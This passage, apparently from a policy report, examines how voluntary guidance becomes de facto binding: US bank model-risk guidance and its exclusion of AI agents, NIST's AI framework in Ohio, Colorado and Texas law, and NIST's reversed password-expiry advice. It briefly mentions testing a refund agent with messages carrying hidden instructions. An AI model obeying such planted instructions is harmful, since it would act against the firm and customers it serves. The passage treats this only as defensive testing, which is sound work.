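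The regulator needs a legal basis for that last step, and ignoring guidance isn't itself against the law. But federal law lets regulators act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, a phrase it doesn't define. Guidance can fill that gap, much as security advice helped the ICO decide what "appropriate" meant in the Capita case. Banks usually give in long before a court considers whether the guidance was right. Examination findings are confidential, so other banks tend to rely on consultants and auditors to tell them what examiners want. These advisers have seen several examinations and may generalise from the strictest.

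If a validation costs $25,000, the bank with six models pays $150,000 to validate them all every year, compared with an average of $50,000 a year on its old schedule. It might well pay the extra $100,000 to avoid an argument with the agency that rates it, even if the models have barely changed.

### The annual validation that nobody required

Banks paid for validations like these. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year and should never have been read that way (*Model Risk Management*, 2025). The OCC defines community banks as those with up to $30 billion in assets.

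In their 2011 guidance, the agencies told banks to review each model at least once a year, but this review could just confirm that earlier validation work was still good enough. They also called it good practice to repeat the full validation "at some fixed interval", without specifying one. Some readers mistakenly took this interval to be a year too. The OCC reported that even small banks with simple models had carried out full annual validations, or had set up their own modelling teams in case a supplier's model failed, regardless of whether their risks justified it.

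The bulletin does not identify who misread the guidance. But the OCC promised not to give a bank "negative supervisory feedback" solely for how often it validated its models, if the bank had chosen the schedule reasonably. It also promised to repeat the point to its own examination teams. These promises suggest that some examiners had misread the guidance, as well as banks.

The OCC did not say how many banks had treated its advice as a requirement, and it had a reason to stress the problem because it was trying to reduce regulatory burden at the time. Still, an admission from the regulator is better evidence than a complaint from a bank would be.

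### Disclaimers in 2018 and 2021

The agencies had already tried to prevent this. In September 2018 five federal regulators, including these three, said that guidance does not have the force of law, that they did not take enforcement action on the basis of it, and that examiners would not criticise a bank for "violating" it. In 2021, after banking trade associations petitioned for a binding version, the agencies wrote these principles into their regulations and clarified that the principles also ruled out criticism for "non-compliance" with guidance.

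Examiners could still refer to guidance as an example of safe and sound practice. An examiner who thought that a bank validated its models too rarely could call this a weakness in risk management rather than a "violation". The bank would have had to do the same work to satisfy the examiner.

Senator Thom Tillis asked GAO whether SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Federal Reserve, which had never sent SR 11-7 to Congress, replied that its supervisory letters are not binding. GAO concluded in October 2019 that SR 11-7 was still a rule because it had a substantial impact on activities at the core of a bank's business. The opinion did not make the guidance binding on banks, and SR 11-7 stayed in use for another six and a half years.

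The disclaimers seem to have changed little in practice, at least on validation. The OCC was still correcting the annual validation requirement more than four years after the 2021 rules. But bank examinations are confidential, so examiners may have stopped insisting on some other practices without anyone outside the banks knowing.

A later reform may matter more because it restricts the written findings themselves. The OCC has revised its policy on matters requiring attention to fit a new joint rule from the regulators, and has published the policy for the first time. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that the aim is to concentrate on problems that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or compliance with the law. A complaint about the date of a validation would be harder to justify under that test. But the test could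 also delay criticism of a dangerous system that hasn't yet caused a loss. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee raised a similar concern about risks from AI and asked regulators to scrap their new limits on criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a booklet from its examiners' handbook, its 1997 advice on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The Federal Reserve's version of the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), keeps validation and effective challenge but is much less specific about what a bank should do.

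| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, with less expected of small ones | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how the bank uses it |
| Full validation | At some fixed interval | No interval |
| Board of directors | Sets up and oversees the system | No specific duties |
| Departing from the guidance | Banks "should ensure" that policies are consistent with it | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
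| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies' promise not to criticise banks for departing from the guidance is the clearest disclaimer they have attached to it. A footnote adds that regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* likewise tells clients that departing from the guidance is not enough for criticism, but that weak risk management linked to an unsafe practice can be.

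So a large bank could ignore SR 26-2, and examiners would have no grounds to object as long as its models worked. If a badly tested model then caused heavy losses, examiners would have to explain what safe practice would have looked like, and SR 26-2 would be an obvious source. The guidance could again become a requirement in practice this way, although examiners would need a more serious problem than before to start the process.

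### Why the agencies left out AI agents

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 still covers other kinds of AI. If a bank uses a statistical model to score card payments for fraud and an AI agent that reads the score and decides whether to refund the customer, the guidance applies to the model but not to the agent. For the agent, the agencies say only that the bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls.

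There is a good argument for not extending the 2011 validation method to AI agents. The method works best on a model that produces a number, because the bank can compare the number with what happened. An agent might take a dozen steps to settle one dispute, and its supplier might change the underlying model several times before the next annual review. If the agencies had extended the method to agents, banks could have spent years producing validation reports on systems that had already changed. The annual validation requirement lasted for years although it was not in the guidance, and a mistake written into the guidance would probably be harder to remove.

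The agencies have given no advice on agents, so banks have no agreed benchmark. Even a bank with a well-controlled agent can't show an examiner that it followed official advice. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of their concerns about agents themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that the speed of change makes definitive guidance impractical but points out that banks must still deal with the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks examiners already have some suitable tools.

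The exclusion was probably broader than it needed to be. A bank can keep a list of its agents and have someone independent try to make them misbehave without knowing what next year's models will be like. The agencies could have kept the guidance on those two practices for agents and dropped the parts about comparing forecasts with outcomes.

In April the OCC said that the agencies would instead issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including AI agents. In May the law firm Orrick (2026) reported that the answers might inform future supervisory expectations. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there is no sign that the agencies have issued it since.

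### Examiners' questions about agents

On 12 June, eight weeks after the exclusion, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the questions covered governance, the risks of relying on suppliers, and kill switches, which shut an AI system down. A bank that has to tell an examiner it has no kill switch will probably get one before the next visit. That may be sensible, but the bank will have acted on a question asked in a private meeting rather than on published guidance that others could criticise.

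State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, were more open about what they might ask. In September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), so banks could read them in advance.

The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners that uses the administration's new name for AI. It applies mainly to generative AI and agents, which the April guidance had left out. It divides the subject into sixteen components, including human oversight, testing, cybersecurity and the bank's ability to recover if an agent fails. Controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, even if the technology is simple. For example, the OCC says that a basic agent that can start transactions could be riskier than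 a sophisticated model that only helps staff to draft documents.

The framework comes with even more disclaimers than SR 26-2. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it creates no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks still seem likely to do so, because a prudent compliance officer will prepare for all sixteen topics that examiners have in mind.

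Lawyers are already helping to turn the OCC's AI framework into a standard for banks. Nine days after the OCC published it, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) listed points for banks "to be aware of" when they use AI. The firm repeated the OCC's disclaimer accurately, but added that the document gives insight into what examiners may consider. The OCC does not require banks to define a separate "risk appetite" for AI, meaning the amount of risk they are willing to accept from it. But according to Morrison Foerster, the OCC says, among its illustrations of good governance, that the board "may establish" one. A bank that wants to look careful could easily treat that option as a requirement, as happened with annual validation.

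The disclaimer would not automatically stop an injured customer from using the framework in court, since the judge in *Cook*, the cruise ship case, admitted even draft guidelines. The bank could reply that the OCC wrote the framework for examiners and told banks they need not use it. A judge might well exclude the framework or give it little weight.

*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) describes state attorneys general who want firmer rules from Congress. Federal agencies, by contrast, had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

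### The British approach

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has been more direct. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, sets out what it expects of banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The statement's five principles cover mostly the same topics as the 2011 American guidance, and the PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the work.

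The PRA's May 2023 statement defines models to include methods whose output is not a number, so it can cover generative AI. Unlike SR 26-2, it does not exclude agents. This gives large British banks a benchmark that their American competitors lack. But the statement was published before banks were using agents widely, so these banks still have to work out how to validate a system that acts on its own and may change when its supplier updates it.

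## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework in state laws

Bank examiners can press a firm to follow guidance that no statute requires. Some American states have acted more openly by writing NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), or similar standards, into law. Colorado went furthest, but repealed its act before it took effect. Texas gives firms a defence that refers to a NIST document, although the defence is narrower than some lawyers' summaries suggest.

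### The framework's four functions

NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023 "for voluntary use", as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page puts it. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under these headings NIST lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, and Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, counts 72 of them. The online retailer with the refund agent could apply one from each function like this:

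| Function | One of its outcomes | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | The organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements for its AI | List the consumer and data protection laws that apply to refunds |
| Map | It understands and documents what the system is for and where it will be used | Record that the agent may refund orders but may not change bank details |
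| Measure | It evaluates and documents the system's security | Send the agent messages with instructions hidden in them |
| Manage | It can override or shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways, and staff know whose job that is | Name the person who can stop the agent's payments at night |

These steps are sensible, but it is hard to say when a firm has done enough of them. Two retailers could each evaluate and document its agent's security in very different ways. One might send its agent 20 hostile messages, find that it obeys three, record the result and change nothing. The other might send 2,000 and cap the agent's payouts because of what it finds.

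The framework does little to help an outsider tell them apart. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening section, leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept where no other rules settle it, except that a firm should stop using a system while it is causing severe harm. NIST also acknowledges that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and that firms can game the existing measures. Government assessors could give LOGZONE, the Navy contractor, a score of -170 because SP 800-171 is a list of specific controls, but they could not score a firm against the AI RMF in the same way.

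NIST reasonably wrote the framework in broad terms so that hospitals, banks and shops could all use the same document. That breadth becomes a problem when a firm's liability depends on whether it complied.

The Generative AI Profile, a companion document from July 2024, is more specific. It covers 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions. It also warns about instructions hidden in material that a model reads. But NIST expects organisations to choose the actions that suit their own goals and priorities, so it is still unclear how many a firm could leave out and still claim to comply.

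### Ohio's defence for data breaches

The model for these AI laws comes from computer security. In 2018 Ohio passed a Data Protection Act that gives a business an affirmative defence to data breach lawsuits if it has a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to one of the frameworks listed in the act. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171 and the CIS Controls, which the ICO cited against Capita. A small firm with little sensitive data can have a simpler programme than a large one.

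Suppose hackers steal customer records from a furniture shop in Cleveland, and a customer sues for negligence. Ordinarily, a jury could find the shop careless even if it showed that it followed the CIS Controls. Under the Ohio act, the shop defeats the claim if it proves that its programme conformed to them. The defence applies to negligence and other tort claims, but not to claims for breach of contract.

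The legislators also wrote that they were not setting a minimum standard, and that a business would not be liable merely for lacking such a programme. But a customer could still offer the CIS Controls as evidence of what a careful business would have done, as the family did with the playground guidelines in *Elledge*.

Ohio's defence is easier to apply than one based on the AI RMF because several of the listed frameworks contain specific controls. An expert can check whether the shop restricts its administrator accounts, but would find it much harder to check whether the shop "understands" its AI system.

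### Colorado's act and its repeal

Under Colorado's 2024 act, following a risk framework was both a duty and part of a legal defence. The act covered "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. According to Fryc, it was the first American law to require deployers to run a risk programme in line with the AI RMF, ISO 42001 (an international standard) or another recognised framework.

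The defence applied if the state's attorney general accused a developer or deployer of a violation. According to Colorado Capitol Watch, the firm had to both have a programme that complied with a recognised framework and take specified steps to discover and correct violations.

A separate provision of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if they complied with their duties under the act and the attorney general's rules. This presumption did not depend on following the NIST framework.

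These provisions never applied to anyone. Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the act, and businesses lobbied against it for the next two years. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing the act. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and that a magistrate judge barred enforcement on 27 April.

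Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the attorney general and xAI had jointly asked for the order. The court had not decided whether the act was lawful. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to take effect.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Deployers must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider it. The new act does not require a risk programme or refer to NIST. It also rules out the kind of protection the old act offered, because complying with it is not a defence under any other law.

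EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the legislature had removed important safety requirements, including the duty to assess a system's likely impact. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the new law still has some force. In a discrimination case, a court will now divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame, and neither can use a contract to pass liability for its own discrimination to the other. Having to pay its own share gives a deployer a reason to test the software first. But someone who lost a job or a loan has to bring the case, and may not realise that the software discriminated. EPIC's criticism therefore still seems right about prevention, even if the new law has some force.

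The retailer's refund agent would probably have fallen outside both acts, because refunds are not among the decisions they cover.

### What the Texas statute grants

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue under it. The penalty is up to $200,000 for a violation that the firm can't fix, and more if the violation continues. Summaries of the law disagree about what a firm gains by following NIST's advice.

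The Texas law creates "a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care as required under this chapter". Every defendant gets this presumption, including one that has never used the NIST framework. Its effect is unclear, because nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. Most of the bans on private firms depend on what the firm intended. An earlier Texas bill would have imposed a duty of reasonable care, and the presumption may be left over from it.

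NIST comes up in a different subsection. A defendant is not liable if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" any of these:

- feedback from someone who believes that a violation has occurred
- testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognised framework

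The profile therefore matters only for internal reviews. An employer that follows it closely but learns of a violation from the attorney general's letter has no defence under this subsection, because it did not discover the violation in any of the listed ways. Another employer that has ignored NIST but finds the same violation in a test does have a defence.

The law firm Jackson Walker's summary, *Texas 89th Legislature*, omits the internal review, which makes compliance with the profile look like a complete defence. Fryc likewise describes an affirmative defence for firms that comply with NIST's framework. An article on Mondaq comes closer to the statute by calling the defence "self-discovery". A client who read only the first two might pay for a NIST programme, never look for violations and wrongly believe it was safe.

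Read literally, Texas's defence doesn't require a firm to fix the violation it discovers, whereas Colorado's did. A court might well refuse to protect a firm that found a violation and carried on regardless. Texas separately encourages correction by barring the attorney general from suing a firm that cures a violation within 60 days of being told about it and changes its policies to prevent another.

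The defence applies only in cases brought by the attorney general. If the refund agent pays a fraudster and a Texas customer sues the retailer for negligence, the statute doesn't protect the retailer, though it can still offer its compliance with the profile as evidence of care. Ohio's defence would help the retailer more, because it defeats the customer's claim.

A NIST programme could also help the retailer answer the attorney general's questions, because a firm that has followed the framework should have the answers on file. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask how a firm measures its system's performance, what limitations it knows about and how it monitors the system in use.

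### California, New York and Montana

California and New York regulate frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models. Fryc explains that California requires them to disclose whether and how far they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. New York's law is similar. A developer can satisfy a disclosure rule without following NIST, as long as it is honest about what it does instead. Customers and journalists can compare the published account with the developer's conduct, which puts pressure on the developer.

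Neither law applies to a retailer that only uses a model. The retailer could read the developer's disclosures before choosing a model, but they would not show whether the retailer's own payment system was safe.

Montana's law covers deployers only if they use AI in critical infrastructure, such as a power network. They must have a risk policy that takes recognised standards into account. This duty is looser than Colorado's was, because an operator could consider a NIST recommendation and reject it for a good reason. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure. A finished profile would give Montana's operators more specific practices to consider than the general framework does.

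| State | Who the law covers | Role of the standard | Legal benefit of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Businesses sued over data breaches | Voluntary | Defeats negligence and other tort claims |
| Colorado, 2024 act (repealed) | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Required for deployers | Part of a defence against the attorney general |
| Texas | Developers and deployers | Voluntary | A defence if an internal review discovers the violation |
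| California and New York | Frontier developers | They must disclose how they use standards | No defence |
| Montana | Deployers in critical infrastructure | They must take standards into account | Helps to meet the duty |

### Which edition counts

A legislature that refers to a NIST document has to choose between a static reference, which fixes one edition, and a dynamic reference, which follows the latest. The Pentagon's contract clause on SP 800-171 originally followed new editions, but the department later fixed it at Revision 2. Texas chose a dynamic reference when it wrote "most recent version".

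The choice matters now because NIST is revising the AI RMF. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a compliance blog post, reported in March that the four functions would stay and that NIST had not yet published a new version.

If Texas law had specified the July 2024 edition of the Generative AI Profile, firms could plan around a fixed text. But the state would keep rewarding firms for following advice written before most businesses used AI agents. Only the Texas Legislature could update the reference, and it normally meets every other year.

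With the dynamic reference, any change to the profile, good or bad, would count in Texas as soon as NIST made it, without a vote by the legislature. NIST could add good advice on agents, for example. But if it deleted the advice on testing for biased results, a Texas employer could drop those tests and still say that it substantially complied, although Texas would still ban intentional discrimination. Some state courts have struck down dynamic references, holding that a legislature can't give its lawmaking power to another body.

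The Texas statute refers to the profile, not the framework itself. If NIST revises only the framework, the "most recent version" of the profile will still be the 2024 one, built on a framework that NIST has replaced. The statute also has no transition period, so if NIST issues a longer profile, a firm that complied with the old one might immediately have to argue that it still "substantially" complies. Ohio dealt with this better by giving businesses a year to adapt to a new edition, which keeps the law up to date without requiring firms to rewrite their programmes immediately.

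A change in federal terminology could also lead to disputes over which document the Texas statute means. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their documents. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that state laws keep the old term and that agencies need not rewrite existing documents. The next day NIST still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name, on a page now headed "Super intelligence". The Texas statute gives the profile's full title, which contains "Artificial Intelligence" twice. If NIST renames the next edition, a lawyer could argue that it is a new document and not the most recent version of the old one. A judge would probably reject the argument, but the firm would still have to pay to contest it.

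### Whether following a framework should be a defence

The main argument for a statutory defence is that it gives firms a reason to take precautions before anyone is hurt. NIST acknowledges that using the AI RMF will not by itself provide the right incentives. A statute can provide an incentive, and it can also give firms more credit for following guidance than negligence law does. A small retailer that can't estimate the chance of a fraud would at least know which precautions to spend money on.

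A defence can also make it safer for firms to look for their own faults. Managers who expect their findings to appear in court may test less or write less down. Capita's penetration tests became some of the strongest evidence against it, and DaimlerChrysler's managers ordered the destruction of minutes that recorded safety concerns. A firm that can escape liability by finding and correcting a violation has a reason to keep looking.

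However, a defence weakens the claims of people the firm has harmed, and it may reward firms for paperwork. In the earlier refund example, a payout cap cost the retailer $5,000 a year and saved its customers an expected $40,000. If those customers can sue and win, the retailer has a clear financial reason to pay for the cap.

Now suppose that a documented risk programme defeats all their claims, and that the retailer can comply with the framework without a cap because it sets its own risk tolerance. The retailer then saves money by leaving the cap out, and its customers bear the much larger loss. The retailer might still buy the cap for fear of losing those customers, but it would no longer have a legal reason to.

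Making the test for compliance stricter would help, but it would also remove much of the certainty that firms want from a defence. The AI RMF's outcomes are so broad that the two sides would hire experts to argue about whether the retailer had "evaluated" its agent properly, much as they would have argued about reasonable care without the statute. The framework is therefore a poor basis for a complete defence. A list of specific controls, as in Ohio, is better, although it can go out of date.

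Colorado's defence, which would have required a firm to discover and correct its violation, is the easiest to justify. The firm could not have relied on its programme alone, and the person affected might have seen the violation fixed. Colorado repealed the defence before anyone could tell whether it changed how firms behaved.

### Pending bills and federal pressure

Other states were considering similar laws when Fryc reviewed them in March 2026. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would have protected firms from some product liability suits. To qualify, developers would have had to test their systems and send the state attorney general a data sheet that included the results of attempts to make the system misbehave. Deployers would have needed only a risk programme based on recognised standards. That is a light condition for the firm that decides what an agent can access, and it would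 make the weakness of the AI RMF a problem in cases brought by injured people.

Washington's bill would have presumed that a firm met the state's requirements if it followed the AI RMF or ISO 42001. A New York bill addressed the question of editions differently, by letting the state attorney general, an elected official, designate alternatives to NIST's framework. All of these were proposals in March, and it is unclear whether any has since become law.

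From the start, there has been a risk that Congress would override the state laws. When the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, signed H.B. 149 in June 2025, a pending federal budget bill contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In a message published by his office, Abbott explained that he was signing because it was unclear what federal law would eventually be. The US Senate removed the ban from the budget bill nine days after he signed.

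President Trump challenged state AI laws in an executive order of 11 December 2025, and the Justice Department set up a task force to fight them in court. GLACIS (2026), a compliance company, noted in June that only Congress or a court can override a state law and that neither had done so. Colorado's legislature repealed the state's AI act itself, but did so while the Justice Department was supporting xAI's lawsuit against the act. The court order that paused enforcement of the act also covered any replacement, so xAI still had a chance to delay the new law.

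A federal override of state AI laws might not end the use of NIST's framework in court. If Congress blocked only laws written specifically for AI, it would remove the Texas defence, one of the few statutory benefits for firms that follow the framework. Ordinary negligence law would remain, so a customer suing a retailer could still show a jury the framework as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

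## NIST's password expiry advice and its withdrawal

NIST's AI framework is too new for anyone to know how sound its advice will prove. NIST's password advice is more than 20 years old, and NIST has since reversed much of it. Many organisations that based their password rules on NIST's advice made staff choose complicated passwords and replace them every few months. NIST advised against forced changes in 2017, but Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues found in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (2023) that 45% of the German firms they surveyed still required them.

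### What NIST wrote in 2004

NIST published the first edition of Special Publication 800-63, its guideline on logging in to government systems over the internet, in June 2004. *Recommendation for Electronic Authentication* (Burr, Polk and Dodson, 2004), a draft from that January, was addressed to federal agencies, but other organisations could use it voluntarily. An eight-page appendix explained how to estimate the strength of a password.

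The appendix measured strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. Strength is easy to calculate for a random password, but people rarely choose at random, so NIST used the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate of how hard it is to guess the next letter in ordinary English. NIST counted 4 bits for the first character, 2 for each of the next seven and fewer for each one after that. It added up to 6 bits if the system rejected common words, and another 6 if the system required capitals and non-alphabetic characters.

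| Eight-character password | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| The user chooses freely | 18 bits |
| The system rejects common words | 24 bits |
| The system also requires capitals and symbols | 30 bits |
| A computer picks it at random | 52.7 bits |

The 6-bit bonus for capitals and symbols implied that they made a password 64 times harder to guess. NIST had little evidence for this. In the 2006 version of its *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, it admitted that "we do not have much data" on the passwords people choose under particular rules, and called its method "a very rough rule of thumb". It expected people to put the capital at the start and the symbol at the end. It also warned that requiring random-looking passwords would backfire because people would write them down.

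This appendix does not contain the 90-day rule, though several journalists traced the rule to it, including Reilly (2017) in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*. The appendix mentions regular changes only in worked examples, one with a change every two years and one with a change every ten.

In the two-year example, the system has 30-bit passwords and locks an account for 24 hours after six wrong guesses. An attacker can therefore make 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses before the password changes. NIST allowed about 65,000 guesses over a password's life, which would take almost 30 years at that rate, so its calculation did not justify changing the password every 90 days. Supporters of expiry also hoped to shut out attackers who had already stolen a password, but the appendix has no evidence on whether that works.

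Password expiry was much older than the appendix. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) cites a US Defense Department guideline from 1985. Gerlitz and colleagues explain that 90 days once seemed a reasonable compromise, short enough that a password would change before an attacker could work it out and long enough for users to tolerate. As with the annual validation of bank models, people came to believe that an official document set a stricter rule than it did.

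Bill Burr, who wrote the appendix, told the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2017, "Much of what I did I now regret." According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, he had looked for data to base his advice on, but found none and was under pressure to finish. Alphr's *Much of what I did, I regret* reports that he took most of it from a white paper written in the 1980s. In the *Journal* passage reproduced in Slashdot's *The Man Who Wrote the Password Rules Regrets Doing So*, he complained that people who had to change their passwords every 90 days mostly made small, predictable changes. His appendix did not contain the 90-day rule, though he seems to have accepted the blame for it.

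### Guessing new passwords from old ones

Zhang and colleagues were the first to measure on a large scale whether expiry shuts out an attacker who already has someone's password. The University of North Carolina, where they worked, made people change their passwords every three months. It gave them 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, without the owners' names. Each account had 4 to 15 passwords, in the order the owner chose them.

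The researchers first unscrambled as many passwords as they could, recovering 31,075. They kept 7,752 accounts for which they knew at least one password that the owner had later replaced. For each account, they took an old password and tried to reach a later one by making small edits, such as changing a 1 to a 2, doubling an exclamation mark or moving the digits to the front. They trained a program on four fifths of the accounts to choose which edits to try first, then tested it on the remaining fifth.

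An attacker who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can make unlimited guesses. In that situation, the program found the new password for 41% of accounts, averaging under three seconds for each one it broke. A login page usually locks an account after a few wrong guesses, but the program still got into 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average, or 13% with a strict limit of five. The most successful single edit was changing a 1 to a 2.

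Complicated passwords did not solve the problem. When the researchers ranked the accounts by NIST's estimate of password strength, the program broke 40% of the strongest fifth but only 22% of the second-weakest fifth. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that people who had worked hard to invent one good password were unwilling to do it again. If they were right, the complexity rule made the expiry rule less useful.

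The data came from one university, and the researchers left out about a quarter of the accounts, mostly because they could not crack any of those accounts' passwords. Even if the program would have failed on all of them, it would still have broken into about 31% of the total. It failed on 59% of the accounts it attacked, so the study shows that expiry was a weak precaution but not a useless one.

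Expiry also tends to come too late. If a thief steals a password at a random point in a 90-day cycle, the owner will change it 45 days later on average. Gerlitz and colleagues cite the security company Agari, which found that attackers used half of the stolen logins it studied within twelve hours.

Critics also suspected that forced changes made people choose worse passwords. In *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues used two online surveys to ask people how they responded to these changes. According to Gerlitz and colleagues' summary, many just modified their old password, but they did not seem to choose weaker passwords than when they created new ones. People whose employers required changes were more likely to store their main work password in a web browser, which could help or harm security depending on how they used the browser.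 The surveys rely on people's own accounts, but they suggest that expiry had smaller harms and benefits than its critics and supporters expected.

### NIST's reversal in 2017 and 2025

NIST did not act on the 2010 study in its next revision, published in December 2011. Morgan (2011), in *Password scheme design tool*, a message to a university mailing list, noted that the revision still had the appendix on password strength. Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2016), in *Revisiting Password Rules*, reviewed research that challenged several pieces of standard advice, including frequent password changes. The British government published new password guidance in 2015, and NIST took largely the same approach in 2017, according to the security blog Bentham's Gaze.

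Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes digital ID guidelines, eliminates changing of passwords* dates NIST's final text to June 2017, after more than a year of public consultation. In it, NIST wrote that organisations "SHOULD NOT" make people change passwords periodically or include particular types of character, but had to force a change if they had evidence that a password was compromised. In July 2025, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed "SHOULD NOT" to "SHALL NOT", which prohibited both requirements. A company that still requires a change every 90 days therefore can't claim to follow the current guidelines in full.

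By then NIST had much of the data it had lacked in 2004, because criminals had leaked huge numbers of real passwords. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the 2025 guidelines, explains that complexity rules help less than people first thought. Someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!" if the system requires a capital, a number and a symbol, and attackers know this. NIST now relies mainly on longer passwords, a ban on common ones and a limit on wrong guesses.

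### How long organisations kept the old rules

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommended password changes "at appropriate intervals" until the beginning of 2020. It then told organisations to avoid changes based only on the passage of time. Gerlitz and colleagues compared a 2019 survey with three later ones to see how quickly companies responded.

| What firms reported about their password rules | 2019 (54 firms) | 2023 (80 firms) |
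|---|---|---|
| They required regular changes | 72% | 35% |
| They required a change every 90 days | 33% | 6% |
| They had explicitly dropped regular changes | 2% | 22.5% |

These figures come from firms' own descriptions of their rules. In 2023, 35% of firms described a rule requiring expiry, but 45% said they required it when the researchers asked directly. The 2019 figure is probably too low for the same reason, so the fall was real, but expiry was still common in 2023, three years after BSI dropped it and almost six years after NIST did.

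The researchers recruited firms through BSI's own newsletter, so they should have been among the first to hear about the new advice, but a quarter of those that answered in late 2020 did not know about it. Firms that never read the newsletter may have been slower to hear. But a firm that takes security very seriously might also keep password expiry as an extra precaution, so the sample could either overstate or understate how widely firms followed the new advice.

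The software company d.vinci announced that by 20 May 2021, about 15 months after BSI's reversal, it would stop forcing its users to change their passwords. It had required a change every 90 days, which it said followed BSI's recommendations, although the passage BSI withdrew did not specify 90 days. The public has also been slow to change. Ruhr University Bochum's *Why the "Change Your Password Day" is Outdated* (2025) criticised media outlets for still urging people to change their passwords every 1 February.

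Some companies had to keep expiring passwords because the payment card standard PCI-DSS required changes at least every 90 days. Its 2022 edition limited the rule to accounts protected only by a password and let companies use continuous risk checks instead. The previous edition remained valid until March 2024, almost seven years after NIST's reversal.

NIST's own documents also became inconsistent with each other. Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which the Pentagon still imposes on contractors, does not require passwords to expire, but one of its 110 requirements is to enforce "a minimum password complexity". Contractors usually meet this requirement by demanding a mix of character types, which NIST now tells organisations not to do.

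### Why the copied rules lasted

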